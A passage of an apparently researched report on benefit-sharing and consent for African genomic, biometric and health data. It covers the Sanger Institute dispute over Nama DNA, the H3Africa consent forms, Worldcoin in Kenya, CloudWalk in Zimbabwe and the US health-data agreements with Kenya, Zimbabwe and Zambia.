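The stories are even less informative about money. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, a set of slides from an earlier workshop, Abebe, Aruleba and colleagues call the water organisation "Drink US West LLC", the name of an American type of company. In the 2021 article it is a European NGO. The change hardly affects the point about power, but it matters a great deal for benefit-sharing, because a company may have profits to divide and an NGO normally does not. Readers therefore cannot use the stories to work out who profits from African data or by how much.

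Willis (2018), in *The use of composite narratives to present interview findings*, describes a stricter way of combining interviews. Willis merged interviews with 14 current and former British members of parliament into four characters, each drawn from three or four transcripts. Every quotation was verbatim, every other detail came from one of the interviews, and Willis added no motives or feelings that the politicians had not expressed. Abebe and colleagues had good reason to leave out quotations, since they were protecting their interviewees, but the omission means that nobody outside the team can tell which details in the African stories came from an interviewee.

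Even Willis's method cannot show that an interviewee is right. One politician blamed a lack of promotion on speaking out about climate change, and a reviewer remarked that the politician might not be very talented. Willis recommends checking such accounts against other kinds of evidence. Abebe and colleagues provide some, including research on Zambia, where external funders supply up to 90 percent of health research funding and local scholars have little room to negotiate. This makes it easier to believe that funders dictate terms, as they do in the story about the corpus, but it doesn't show what patients or farmers received.

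Perhaps the most serious limitation is that the interviewees were experts. Abebe and colleagues argue that the needs of the people whose data others collect should come first, but they did not interview those people for the stories. The farmers' loss of trust is therefore an expert's impression of how farmers feel. A farmer might care less about where the data are stored than about whether the promised advice on animal disease ever arrived. Okorie and Omino also spoke mostly to professionals, and their first story is mainly about the makers of a dataset. Kelebogile's aunt and her church group send voice notes near the beginning to help with the Setswana names of plants, but they do not appear again.

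### The same story in a second publication

*Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022), a collection of case studies from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, retells the livestock story and the one about gender-based violence. The livestock entry refers readers only to the 2021 article, and the researcher Abeba Birhane is an author of both the article and the collection. The collection is therefore not an independent source for either story.

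The retelling also makes the livestock story sound more like a real event. Leslie and colleagues explain that the stories combine several interviews, but they also write that the names "were pseudonymised", which suggests that a real researcher was given a false name. Abebe and colleagues had said that the stories do not reflect the experience of any single person, community, company or country. The collection places the livestock story among entries on real organisations and laws, so a reader could reasonably conclude that a particular researcher founded a company on farmers' data. That may well have happened somewhere, but neither publication identifies a case.

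## The dispute over African DNA at the Wellcome Sanger Institute

The best-known African case in which the parties are named concerns the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genome research centre near Cambridge in England. In October 2019 newspapers reported whistleblowers' claims that the institute had tried to make money from DNA that African donors had given for research. Stellenbosch University in South Africa, which had supplied some of the DNA, publicly demanded it back. The institute denied wrongdoing. Nobody has publicly shown that it earned anything from the DNA, so the case is better evidence that an African university can lose control of samples than that anyone kept money owed to donors.

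### From South Africa to Cambridge

The Stellenbosch samples came from the Nama, an indigenous people of southern Africa. A conference poster by Malherbe and Harriman, *When Research Collaboration and Equitable Partnerships Go Wrong*, traces their route. Cornelia Malherbe works at Stellenbosch, so this is largely the university's side of the story. It has four steps:

1. Stellenbosch sent the samples to a university in the United States, with export permits and ethics clearances. A material transfer agreement, the contract that governs such a shipment, barred the recipient from passing them on without Stellenbosch's written consent.
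2. The samples moved to a second American university without that consent or a new agreement, apparently when a researcher changed jobs.
3. They went from there to the Sanger Institute, again without Stellenbosch's approval.
4. The institute used the samples and data for commercial purposes.

Singh and Moodley (2021), who also work at Stellenbosch, describe the third step differently in *Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa*. They write that the agreement allowed the samples to be transferred to the institute for genome analysis, and that the dispute began when the institute allegedly shared them with a third party that made gene chips. If so, the institute held the samples legitimately and the dispute is about one later use, whereas on Malherbe and Harriman's account it should never have had them, though the American universities would share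 the blame. Neither account reproduces the agreement, so an outsider cannot tell which is correct.

Differences in law may have contributed. Malherbe and Harriman note that South African law treats extracted DNA as human tissue and American law does not. An American laboratory might therefore have posted a tube of DNA without thinking of it as human tissue, even though the contracts specified South African jurisdiction.

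The university's strongest point is the donors' consent, which covered only research, according to Malherbe and Harriman. TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples*, citing the Daily Mail, adds that donors expected a study of "population history and human evolution". Neither source quotes the consent form.

### What a gene chip takes from a genome

Sequencing reads almost all of a person's DNA. A gene chip, or genotyping array, is cheaper and tests only selected positions where people often differ. Neighbouring differences tend to be inherited together, so software can estimate many untested positions by comparing the results with a panel of sequenced genomes. Both the choice of positions and the estimates work best when the panel includes people of similar ancestry to those being tested. Most chips available in 2015 represented African variation poorly, according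 to H3Africa (Human Heredity and Health in Africa), a consortium of African-led genetics projects.

The disputed chip was probably the Axiom Africa Array, although neither the institute's public denial nor the Stellenbosch poster names it. Thermo Fisher Scientific (2017), an American maker of laboratory equipment, announced the array's "commercial launch" that October and named the institute as co-developer. The design drew on the genomes of 4,956 people, including Nama, Zulu, Egyptians, several Ethiopian groups and 2,000 people from Uganda. Scientists catalogued 94.5 million single-letter differences in their DNA, and the finished chip tested 925,000 variants. The match is imperfect, however, because the company places its Nama participants in Namibia, whereas Malherbe and Harriman describe a South African community.

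A chip of this kind contains no donor's DNA. The manufacturer needs only a list of positions in the genome to make synthetic probes. H3Africa designed a separate chip with the company Illumina, partly from combined data that the Sanger Institute had produced. H3Africa says that Illumina received no individual's genome and was not told how common each variant was. A buyer therefore learns very little about any donor. The objection to the Sanger chip is mainly that donors had not agreed to this use, and much less that it revealed information about them.

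Each person's contribution was also small. A genetics paper, *The recombination landscape of the Khoe-San likely represents the upper limits*, used 84 Nama genomes sequenced for the same resource, about 1.7 percent of the 4,956. If contributors had equally divided a portion of any profit from the chip, the Nama would have received less than 2 percent of that portion. They could have argued for more, because most of their ancestry is rare elsewhere in Africa and they would have been hard to replace with other donors.

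### The accusation and the demand

The whistleblowers, who had worked at the institute, alleged that it planned to build and sell a research tool based on African partners' DNA data. According to Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study*, The Times reported that the allegations covered hundreds of samples and that donors had permitted only non-profit medical research. The Daily Mail described the permitted purpose differently, perhaps because the samples came from several collections with different consent forms.

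Stellenbosch began investigating in early 2019 and in March gave the institute notice to return the samples and data. *A Way to Monetize African People*, a Law in Action blog post summarising the Daily Mail's report, quotes a letter in which the university said it had provided Nama DNA "to be used solely for research purposes" and accused the institute of intending to proceed with commercialisation. Malherbe and Harriman go further, claiming that commercial use had already happened, but they give no sale, contract or date to support this. In October, after the newspaper reports, the university repeated its demand publicly.

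Malherbe and Harriman also report that the institute approached Stellenbosch to discuss benefit-sharing, but only after the whistleblowers had come forward. The university refused, reasoning that it had no authority to negotiate a share of the proceeds because donors had never consented to commercial use. Instead, it asked for all commercial activity to stop and for everything to be returned.

This protected the donors' original choice, but it also ruled out a return that some of them might have wanted. The university could have made them an offer and asked for new consent. It did contact the community early on to explain what had happened and request "in-principle support" for its proposed course, but that is a narrower question than whether they would like a share. Wits University's *Academic-industry partnership co-creates a new model for sharing the benefits* (2026) describes a newer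 arrangement with a company, in which community representatives help decide where the benefits go.

### Two investigations

The Sanger Institute replied in October 2019 that the allegations were incorrect. It said it had not commercialised any product based on the research, had received no revenue and would receive none. It attributed the partners' concern to a "potential commercialisation proposal" from one person who worked there at the time, and said it had not pursued the proposal. It also cited two investigations that had found no wrongdoing.

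A whistleblowing complaint was made in April 2018 against the Sanger Institute's director and other senior staff. The board of the charity that runs the institute commissioned a barrister, Thomas Kibling, to investigate. According to the institute's *Result of independent investigation into whistleblowing allegations released*, the complaint covered bullying, gender discrimination, misuse of funds and "wrongful exploitation of scientific work for commercial purposes". Kibling upheld none of the allegations. The institute published a redacted executive summary with his recommendations.

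Commercial exploitation was one allegation in a much wider complaint about how managers treated staff. In *Statement from GRL Board accepting the findings of the independent investigation*, Stratton and Willetts announced follow-up steps for the institute and its board on gender balance and an appeal procedure for departing scientists. None of these steps mentioned African data. Else (2018), in *Sanger whistle-blowers dispute findings that cleared management of bullying*, reported in Nature that some current and former employees rejected the findings and considered the investigation flawed, while the institute stood by it. According to Sansom (2020), in the podcast *Genetics and ethics*, the institute had fired two whistleblowers by January 2020.

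The second investigation was narrower and more relevant to the dispute. Intellectual-property lawyers reviewed the allegations for the institute and concluded that it had not breached a contract or infringed anyone's intellectual property. This does not necessarily contradict Stellenbosch. The university's agreement was with its American partner, and an organisation cannot normally breach an agreement it never signed. The samples could therefore have left the United States in violation of Stellenbosch's terms without the institute breaching any of its own contracts. The lawyers' finding also does not settle what the Nama donors had consented to, which the institute's summary of the review does not address.

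### What nobody disputes, and the missing money

Both sides accept that the institute received DNA data from African partners for research, that someone there proposed a commercial use, and that partners objected. They disagree about whether the institute adopted the proposal. Stellenbosch University said in October 2019 that it had a written undertaking from the institute that commercial activities "have been stopped". The institute maintained that it had never pursued the proposal. Both statements could be true, because the university had demanded an end to "any current or planned" activities and the undertaking may have referred only to plans.

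The launch of the Axiom array is harder to reconcile with the denial. If it is the disputed chip, a commercial product existed a year and a half before Stellenbosch's notice. The institute could still truthfully say that it had commercialised nothing, since Thermo Fisher was the seller, and the institute may have taken no fee or royalty. Its statement that it did not pursue the proposal would then make sense only if the proposal concerned another product or deal. Thermo Fisher's announcement includes no price, sales figures or mention of any payment to the institute.

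Public evidence shows that a company offered an African gene chip for sale, but does not prove that the institute profited from it. Under the narrow definition of benefit-sharing, the donors' claim to money from the institute is unproven. Their complaint about consent does not depend on a profit. Under Ewuoso and colleagues' rule, nobody should use samples commercially without the donors' agreement, whether or not the use is profitable.

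### Where the samples and data went

Accounts conflict on whether the samples and data were returned. On 16 October 2019, Stellenbosch University told Research Professional News that "all remaining" DNA samples had returned to South Africa "to the best of our knowledge", and that the datasets were being transferred. TimesLIVE reported the same day that the university had received neither samples nor data. One report may have relied on an earlier statement. Malherbe and Harriman later wrote only that Stellenbosch had "reclaimed custodianship" of the samples and data and requested the return of the samples. They did not confirm that the data transfer was completed.

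Returning data also achieves less than returning a tube of DNA, because a laboratory can keep a copy of the data, and results already drawn from it, such as a list of useful variants, remain in use. The paper with the 84 Nama genomes shows that researchers kept using Nama data from the wider resource, although it does not identify those genomes as coming from the samples Stellenbosch wanted returned.

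### Broad consent and the meaning of "research"

Moodley (2020) explains in *Africa's genetic material is still being misused* that once a donor has given broad consent, an ethics committee usually approves each new study, and researchers do not have to ask the donor again. This makes samples far more useful, because scientists can reuse old collections to study new questions without tracing thousands of people. It also requires donors to trust other people's judgement about uses they may never have imagined.

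Consent forms often leave it unclear whether "research" includes research by companies. According to *Webinar report* (Schultz, Agamah and colleagues, 2023), scientists generally used to assume that it did unless the form restricted use to non-profit bodies. H3Africa's chip designers took a similar approach, choosing 350 samples whose donors had either set no restrictions or agreed to general research "with no prohibition on for-profit use". This allowed them to use samples whose forms didn't mention companies.

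Stellenbosch, by contrast, interpreted consent to research in its own forms as ruling out commercial use. The two readings conflict over a gene chip because it is a research tool that a company makes and sells. A donor who agrees to "research only" might mean that nobody should profit from the DNA, or only that nobody should use it outside science, for instance to set insurance premiums.

It is unclear whether South African law permits broad consent. Singh and Moodley read the country's data protection act as requiring specific consent, but note that national guidelines on health research support broad consent. Schultz and colleagues cite the same act as tending to permit it. At least six of the 25 researchers, clinicians, ethics committee members and others whom Singh and Moodley interviewed did not know that different consent models existed. Donors may be warier of broad consent than the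 people who collect their samples. When Moodley's team surveyed 200 South African research participants in 2011 and 2012, almost half opposed leaving future decisions to an ethics committee and wanted researchers to contact them again.

### What H3Africa told its participants

The allegations about the chip led H3Africa to commission three outside scholars, Chadwick, Marshall and Royal, to review its consent documents. Their *H3Africa Report on Informed Consent and Commercialisation* covers 38 documents from 18 of the consortium's 51 projects: 26 adult consent forms, eight assent forms for children and four information sheets.

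| What a project's documents told participants | Projects, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Other researchers may receive the samples | 18 |
| The samples may help to develop drugs or other products | 7 |
| Nobody will sell the samples | 6 |
| Participants will not share in profits from drugs or products | 6 |
| Commercialisation, or companies that sell medicines, may be involved | 4 |

Five projects made both the promise not to sell and the statement about profits, two made only one of them, and 11 made neither. Chadwick and colleagues report no form that offered participants a share of profits. No form that used the word "commercialisation" defined it.

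A promise not to sell samples can also mislead on its own. A project can keep that promise while a drug company uses the samples to develop a profitable medicine, so a participant may wrongly conclude that nobody will make money. Chadwick and colleagues recommend stating plainly on forms whether anyone will sell samples and whether participants will profit, with examples such as a drug or a diagnostic test. They also want researchers to discuss the subject with communities in the local language, because some participants understand commercialisation simply as an exchange of money.

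The review covers about a third of the consortium's projects, and only those whose investigators submitted documents. It is still much better evidence of common practice than the Sanger dispute because it counts forms across many projects, but it cannot show what participants understood or what a nurse told them while they signed.

Participants in an H3Africa webinar in July 2020 generally favoured asking donors again, where possible, about older samples whose consent forms did not mention commercial use. Otherwise, they thought an ethics committee should decide case by case and should not assume that companies may use the samples. Some wanted consent forms to set out a plan for sharing benefits, while others wanted forms to warn people to expect nothing, since no one could guarantee a return.

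### The funder's part in the rules

Schultz and colleagues note that H3Africa's projects had to use broad consent as a condition of their awards. The money, about $180 million, came from the US National Institutes of Health and Wellcome, a British foundation that also funds the Sanger Institute.

A committee of 13 African scientists criticised this arrangement in a 2021 report for the African Academy of Sciences and the African Union's development agency. According to H3Africa's *Give African research participants more say in genomic data, say scientists* (2021), the committee saw a conflict of interest when the same funders pay for research and help write its ethics guidelines. Foreign public funders must show results at home, increasingly as samples and data, and broad consent makes both easier to reuse. One of the 13, the Cameroonian philosopher Godfrey Tangwa, called broad consent "a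 dogma of the funder" and said that African researchers keep quiet for fear of upsetting their funders.

The committee instead recommended tiered consent, which is unrelated to tiered licences. A participant could allow only the original study, also allow later studies of a particular disease, or allow any health research.

The geneticist Charles Rotimi, quoted on the website of NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, objected that genomics owes most of its success to global exchange. He wondered whether the restrictions protected communities or "ethicists and scientists". The United Kingdom's 100,000 Genomes Project also uses broad consent, so funders do not impose the model only on Africans. But the committee worried partly that people join African studies to get medical care, and poor access to a doctor is less common among British patients.

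Tiered consent would not by itself have prevented the Sanger dispute. The three tiers divide research by subject, so ticking "any health research" would not have indicated whether a company could sell a chip. The form would need a separate question about commercial use. According to Malherbe and Harriman, the restrictions already existed and the American partner failed to enforce them. A label or database entry that followed each sample between laboratories might have helped more than a better consent form kept at Stellenbosch.

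### Ebola specimens

Far more samples left West Africa during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, when foreign laboratories received more than 50,000 without state authorisation or proper consent from patients, according to *Challenges to biobanking in LMICs during COVID-19*, an article on research ethics in poorer countries. Most went to unidentified laboratories in rich countries, and some governments later refused to help the World Health Organization count what remained. The lost benefit was mainly scientific, since researchers in Sierra Leone, Guinea and Liberia could not use the samples to study an epidemic that had killed people around them.

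An article about one collection, *The Ministry of Health and Sanitation, Sierra Leone*, reports that about 9,955 leftover diagnostic samples went to Public Health England in 2015 with the Sierra Leonean government's approval. The ministry kept ownership, and the British agency looks after the samples on its behalf. If these are among the 50,000, the claim that the exports lacked state authorisation is too sweeping. However, the government's approval did not amount to consent from the patients, who were being tested for Ebola and had little power to negotiate.

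Sierra Leone has since tightened its rules for clinical trials. *Regulating clinical trials in a resource-limited setting* describes a permit system that requires anyone exporting samples to show evidence of informed consent and a material transfer agreement, and to report each year on the results obtained abroad. Stellenbosch had both the consent and the agreement when its samples left for the United States. A yearly report would have given it another chance to notice that the samples had moved.

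## Face scans, iris scans and health records in court and government records

The public record of the Sanger dispute consists mostly of statements by the two sides, but courts and governments have documented some other deals more fully. A cryptocurrency project paid Kenyans for scans of their irises, Zimbabwe reportedly agreed to give a Chinese company pictures of its citizens' faces, and the United States has asked African governments for health data and specimens alongside offers of aid. Kenyan judges have ruled on the iris scans and the health data, but most public information about the Zimbabwean deal comes from press reports.

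| Deal | Who gave the data | Who received them | What came back | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldcoin, Kenya | 300,000 people or more | The companies behind Worldcoin | Tokens worth about $50 each time | The people scanned |
| CloudWalk, Zimbabwe | The government, from images of citizens | CloudWalk, if the transfer happened | Face-recognition systems, as promised | Mainly state agencies |
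| US agreement, Kenya | The government, from patients' records and specimens | The US government | $1.6 billion planned over five years | The health system, its staff and patients |
| US proposal, Zimbabwe | Nobody, because the government refused | Nobody | An offer of $367 million, now lapsed | Nobody |

### Worldcoin's iris scans

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, offers users a digital ID to prove they are real people. A device called the Orb scanned each user's irises and face, and the user received some of the project's cryptocurrency. The organisations that later sued valued the tokens at about 7,000 Kenyan shillings, or $50, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025).

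Estimates of how many Kenyans took the offer differ. Munga and Mosero (2026), in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, give a figure of around 300,000. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from a research centre at Strathmore University, reports more than 350,000 within a week of the launch, a quarter of Worldcoin's users worldwide. If all of them collected $50 in tokens, the project handed out roughly $15 million to $17.5 million. The tokens were payment for a scan and gave nobody a claim on the companies' income. Like a stake, though, they could rise in price if the project succeeded, and they could also fall.

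In June 2022, Kenya's data protection commissioner told the companies behind Worldcoin to restrict their processing until they gave a lawful basis for it or 60 days had passed. They replied that they would carry on. After the public launch in July 2023, the commissioner's office urged Kenyans to get proper information before disclosing sensitive data. JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported that in August a Nairobi court ordered Worldcoin to stop processing new scans until the court had heard the commissioner's complaint. The office cancelled the companies' registration certificates on 5 September.

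The National Assembly also investigated Worldcoin and found it in breach of Kenyan law, according to the suing organisations' submissions recorded in the judgment. According to The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data*, prosecutors closed a separate inquiry with no police action a few months before the judgment.

Five organisations brought the lawsuit, including the Katiba Institute, which campaigns on constitutional rights, and the Law Society of Kenya. Kenya's Data Protection Act lets only data subjects complain to the commissioner, and an organisation cannot be a data subject, so Justice Roselyne Aburili accepted that the five could go straight to court in the public interest.

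On 5 May 2025 she ruled that the collection was unlawful and breached the constitutional right to privacy. The consent that Worldcoin obtained was neither free, specific nor informed. The companies had told people too little about how they would use the scans, and Orb operators often installed the app and accepted its terms for them. A single agreement covered a broad range of uses, although Kenyan regulations require separate consent for each. The tokens also pressured people who were poor or knew little about their privacy rights, and the court described the scheme as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". The companies had not properly assessed the risks to privacy, as the Act requires, and there was no evidence that they had met the conditions for sending the data abroad.

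The judge gave the companies seven days to destroy the scans under the commissioner's supervision. She also barred them from collecting more scans without an adequate risk assessment and from using the tokens to obtain consent. The applicants had asked her to stop and undo the collection, not to compensate anyone, so she did not need to decide whether $50 was a fair price.

By her reasoning, a larger payment would have made the problem of undue inducement worse, even though it would have answered any complaint that Worldcoin exploited Kenyans by underpaying them. The court criticised the tokens and the poor explanations together, so it is unclear whether it would have objected to payment in shillings to people who understood the risks.

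The applicants sought an order concerning rules on the commercial use of data, which was the closest the case came to the question of who earns from data. The court declined to make the order because the commissioner's office had shown that it was already trying to get such use regulated by law. The Standard reported that the judge had directed the state to publish guidelines, but the published list of orders contradicts this.

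RegTech Africa reported that Kenya's data protection office has since said Worldcoin's systems no longer hold any of the 2023 iris scans. The Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion. None of the court's orders required people to return their tokens, so they kept their payment, though its value may have changed. Keeping the payment and having the scans deleted may be better for contributors than a share of future income would have been, but this result came from the rules on consent, not from any right to something in return for their data.

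### CloudWalk and Zimbabwean faces

In March 2018 Zimbabwe's government signed a partnership with CloudWalk Technology, a Chinese face-recognition company that would help build a national face database, according to Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China's AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020). Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*, citing The Zimbabwe Mail, adds that the company would supply technology for a financial-services network and for security at airports, railway stations and bus stations.

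Face-recognition software trained mostly on Chinese faces tends to make more mistakes with African ones. CloudWalk had already used three-dimensional light technology to make its software work better on darker skin. Its chief executive, Yao, said that differences in facial bones and features mattered too, and that the software would need enough data to learn them. Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database* reported that the Zimbabwean government would share millions of faces with the company. If so, the government was providing pictures of its citizens in partial exchange for the technology, and CloudWalk could use them to improve the software it sold elsewhere.

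Officials said the technology would preserve "law and order", Global Voices reported. Chris Mutsvangwa, an adviser to President Emmerson Mnangagwa, also predicted that Zimbabweans would one day pay for groceries and electricity by scanning their faces. Paying by face might be convenient for shoppers, but a camera at a bus station mainly serves the police and may leave the people it records worse off. Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabweans' face biometrics but trust in voter roll still lacking*, published in 2022, noted that the database could help the authorities find political dissidents and that Zimbabweans could not yet pay by face.

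The Council on Foreign Relations' *Exporting Repression* reports that Beijing promoted the deal as "win-win" diplomacy. Both governments could have gained even if the Zimbabweans whose pictures were in the database gained nothing or had not agreed to the pictures' use.

It is also doubtful whether CloudWalk received the faces. In May 2018 the company was still waiting for the government's database and was training its software on data it had collected itself, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. Political uncertainty before that year's election had affected the project, and Zimbabwe still needed cameras and network infrastructure. According to the 2022 headline, CloudWalk has Zimbabweans' face data, but there appears to be no public record of a handover.

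The terms were unclear from the start. The *Digest* (2018) of the press-freedom organisation MISA Zimbabwe called the details of the agreements signed with China "sketchy" and relied on the Chinese newspaper Global Times for its account of the CloudWalk deal. Writers who cite the case as an example of data extraction can therefore show only that it was planned. Without the contract or a record of the transfer, nobody can determine what Zimbabwe gave or whether the exchange was reasonable.

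### Health data alongside American aid

The American health agreements involve far more money. According to ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, the United States lost access to a global outbreak-tracking network when it left the World Health Organization and has been trying to get the same information through deals with individual countries. The deals also replace aid programmes that the Trump administration cut when it dismantled the US Agency for International Development in 2025. Munga and Mosero count 22 African countries that signed within four months, starting in late 2025.

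The United States wants several kinds of material, including aggregate data (totals, such as the number of people in a county who take HIV drugs) and specimens (physical samples, such as blood, from which a laboratory can read the genetic sequence of a virus). JURIST's *HRW*, which summarises research by Human Rights Watch on seven of the agreements, reports that all seven require the African government to negotiate a further agreement on specimens and to supply genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause epidemics. ProPublica found that some countries have signed separate agreements that require them to start sharing specimens and related data within five days of an American request.

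Data protection law covers some of this material much better than the rest. A patient can invoke it if a ministry sends her medical file abroad, but it helps her much less if a laboratory shares the sequence of the virus that infected her, even though the sequence may be worth more to a vaccine maker than the file.

Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. The U.S. and Kenyan governments' *Cooperation Framework* (2025) sets out about $1.6 billion in American funding over five years, with the yearly amount falling from $414 million in 2026 to $161 million in 2030 as Kenya takes over more of the costs. The 2026 money was to pay for 28,668 full-time health workers and about $95 million of supplies such as HIV drugs, malaria tests and mosquito nets. Over the five years, $175 million was to go to the computer systems that hold health data. Kenya was to increase its own health spending by $850 million.

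Patients would gain a great deal from this aid. About 1.3 million Kenyans were taking HIV drugs when the governments signed, and their records feed the statistics that the United States wanted. Unlike the people in Zimbabwe's face database, these data subjects would have shared in what their state received. That would count as reciprocity, and it could fit the "fair benefit" model of research ethics. But the aid did not depend on what anyone later earned from the data, and the United States had paid for much of the same treatment before.

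The framework gives Kenya little if Kenyan data lead to a profitable product. Its intellectual property clause covers only what the two governments develop jointly, and leaves ownership to be decided case by case. An American company that used a Kenyan virus sequence to develop a vaccine by itself would fall outside that clause. The governments planned to explore local manufacturing and expand Kenya's capacity to make vaccines, but they did not guarantee Kenyans access to any product.

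Munga and Mosero contrast this with a WHO system for sharing pathogens, which has explicit provisions on benefits. They also object that nothing binding stops the United States from reusing the data or passing them on. Under the framework, each government should get the other's written consent before using information for a new purpose or giving it to third parties other than contractors. However, under another clause, the framework creates no legal rights or obligations, so Kenya might have had trouble enforcing this.

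A separate data-sharing agreement was more specific. It ran for seven years, two years longer than the planned funding, and limited American use of the data to activities in the framework, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement*. Kenya could restrict access if the United States cut its funding. The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal* quotes a provision for "aggregate-level data". *Duale dismisses claims Kenya will share personal medical records with US* (Otieno, 2025) reports that the health minister, Aden Duale, denied that personal medical records would go to the United States.

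*Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, an article in the Health and Human Rights Journal, quotes a clause under which Kenya would withhold identifiable information only "to the maximum extent practical". Munga and Mosero add that analysts can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous health data by combining the data with other records.

Kenya seems to have negotiated somewhat better terms on specimens. According to Nation's *Health data access for funding*, an earlier draft would have required Kenya to send physical specimens or put American assistance at risk. In the signed framework, the two governments state only that they intend to continue testing specimens and sharing data on pathogens, subject to Kenyan law, though the framework leaves room for a later agreement on specimens.

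### Zimbabwe's refusal and Zambia's terms

Zimbabwe rejected its proposed agreement with the United States, worth $367 million over five years, and gave unfair exchange as a reason. Government spokesman Nick Mangwana said that the United States wanted virus samples and epidemiological information but did not guarantee access to any vaccines, tests or treatments that might result, the Amsterdam News reported. The United States was also unwilling to share its own epidemiological data. Indonesia made a similar complaint about influenza samples in the 2000s. Mnangagwa's government asked more of the United States than it is known to have asked of CloudWalk in 2018.

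A leaked government memo from December 2025 called the American proposal "lop-sided" and a threat to Zimbabwe's sovereignty, according to Zawya's *US to halt $367mln health funding to Zimbabwe after deal collapse*. The United States responded that it would wind down its support for health programmes in the country. Zimbabwe's refusal keeps patients' specimens out of an arrangement that promised them no resulting medicine, but some of these patients, who had no part in the decision, may lose treatment they already receive.

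Zambia hesitated over similar terms. Health Policy Watch's *Zambia and Zimbabwe back away from prescriptive US health deals* describes a leaked draft that would have required Zambia to supply information on dangerous pathogens for 25 years and other data for 10, in return for five years of funding. The American offer had fallen from $1.5 billion to about $1 billion, which the German broadcaster DW put at less than half of what Zambia had received before Trump took office. Zambia would also have had to commit $340 million in new health spending. In February 2026, its government said the proposal did not match the country's interests.

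Other governments at least obtained clearer wording on privacy. According to the American press release quoted by Munga and Mosero, Senegal's agreement gives the United States no access to private patient data, and Senegalese law continues to apply. This reassures patients about confidentiality but does not promise them a share of any future medicine.

### Kenya's agreement in court

The Consumers Federation of Kenya and other petitioners challenged the Kenyan agreement within a week of its signing, as JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2025) reported. The High Court first suspended the data-sharing provisions and then, on 19 December 2025, the whole framework. According to Radio Generation's *High Court blocks withdrawal of Kenya–US health data case*, the court also refused to let the parties end one of the petitions by agreement, because the case concerned the public interest.

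The High Court of Kenya's December ruling, *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary And Cabinet For Foreign and Diaspora Affairs* (2025), sets out both sides' arguments. Okiya Omtatah, a senator and activist, argued that the government had signed the framework without consulting the public or getting parliament's approval, had committed public money improperly and had exposed private medical data. The government replied that the framework was not legally binding, that nobody had yet implemented it and that the sudden loss of American funding threatened the health system. The judge decided only that Omtatah had an arguable case and that the framework should wait until the court had heard the case.

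The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October, which allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. The government had warned that the suspension threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans. The judges accepted that people who depended on treatment for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria could die if it stopped, and they gave this more weight than the risks of going ahead. This ruling considered what patients would receive more directly than the other Kenyan rulings did. But the judges decided only whether the programme should continue during the dispute. They did not consider whether the aid was a fair return for the data, and they left the constitutional questions open.

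On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared both the framework and the data-sharing agreement unconstitutional. *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), by the Kenyan health-rights organisation KELIN, reports that the process leading to the two agreements violated constitutional requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability. The judge accepted that the framework was not a treaty but considered it binding despite the clause denying it legal force. The executive therefore could not commit Kenyans to it without meaningful public participation.

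The ruling took effect immediately. The judge refused the government's request for 30 days for diplomatic and legislative consultations, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). Unless a higher court intervenes or the two governments make other arrangements, patients may face the interruption that the Court of Appeal wanted to prevent. The grounds for the ruling, as KELIN reports them, would also let Kenya consult the public properly and then sign a new agreement that still did not guarantee its patients access to medicines developed from their specimens.

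## What researchers and participants say they want in return

The Kenyan judge who struck down the health agreement with the United States objected that the government had not properly consulted the public. Researchers have asked some Africans what they want in return for data and samples, mostly in medicine and in small groups. Scientists who supply data tend to ask for authorship, grants and training. Patients and other residents are more likely to ask for test results, affordable treatment and sometimes money.

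### Local benefit in Kilifi

In the first half of 2014, Jao, Kombe and colleagues consulted 60 people connected with a long-established medical research programme in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast (*Research Stakeholders' Views on Benefits and Challenges for Public Health Research Data*, 2015). The group included 24 community representatives chosen by their villages and 11 field workers, who explain studies to participants, seek their consent and collect data. The scientists and health workers gave individual interviews. Everyone else met in groups of four to six for about four hours, partly because many of the representatives did not know that researchers shared data with outsiders.

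Nearly everyone eventually accepted data sharing, and only one representative opposed it throughout. The representatives and field workers mostly supported it because it might improve health in Kenya or in similar places. Many first wanted benefits for their own area but became less particular about who should benefit. One assistant chief compared research data to blood stored at a hospital, which helps whoever is injured in a crash. The more experienced researchers often thought of the wider public from the start, and many assumed the original study had already given participants enough.

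A field worker questioned a common argument among scientists, that data sharing helps people by sparing them unnecessary repeat studies. Studies in Kilifi often come with medical care, so people who are spared a study may also miss that care.

The change in the representatives' views is hard to interpret. They may have understood the subject better after four hours, but they may also have been influenced by the facilitators, who worked for the research programme and had explained the advantages of sharing. Jao and colleagues recognised this risk, so they had the facilitators cover the disadvantages too, and they visited 14 of the representatives at home within a week to see whether their views had lasted. Most community participants kept the condition that the national government should have a say before data left Kenya.

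### What researchers want

Two papers from Stellenbosch University draw on the same 16 online interviews, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The interviews were held between July 2022 and April 2023 with one health researcher from each of 16 African countries. *Data as scientific currency* (Chabilall, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports the problems the researchers described, and *Trust as moral currency* (Brown, Chabilall and colleagues, 2024) reports the remedies they proposed.

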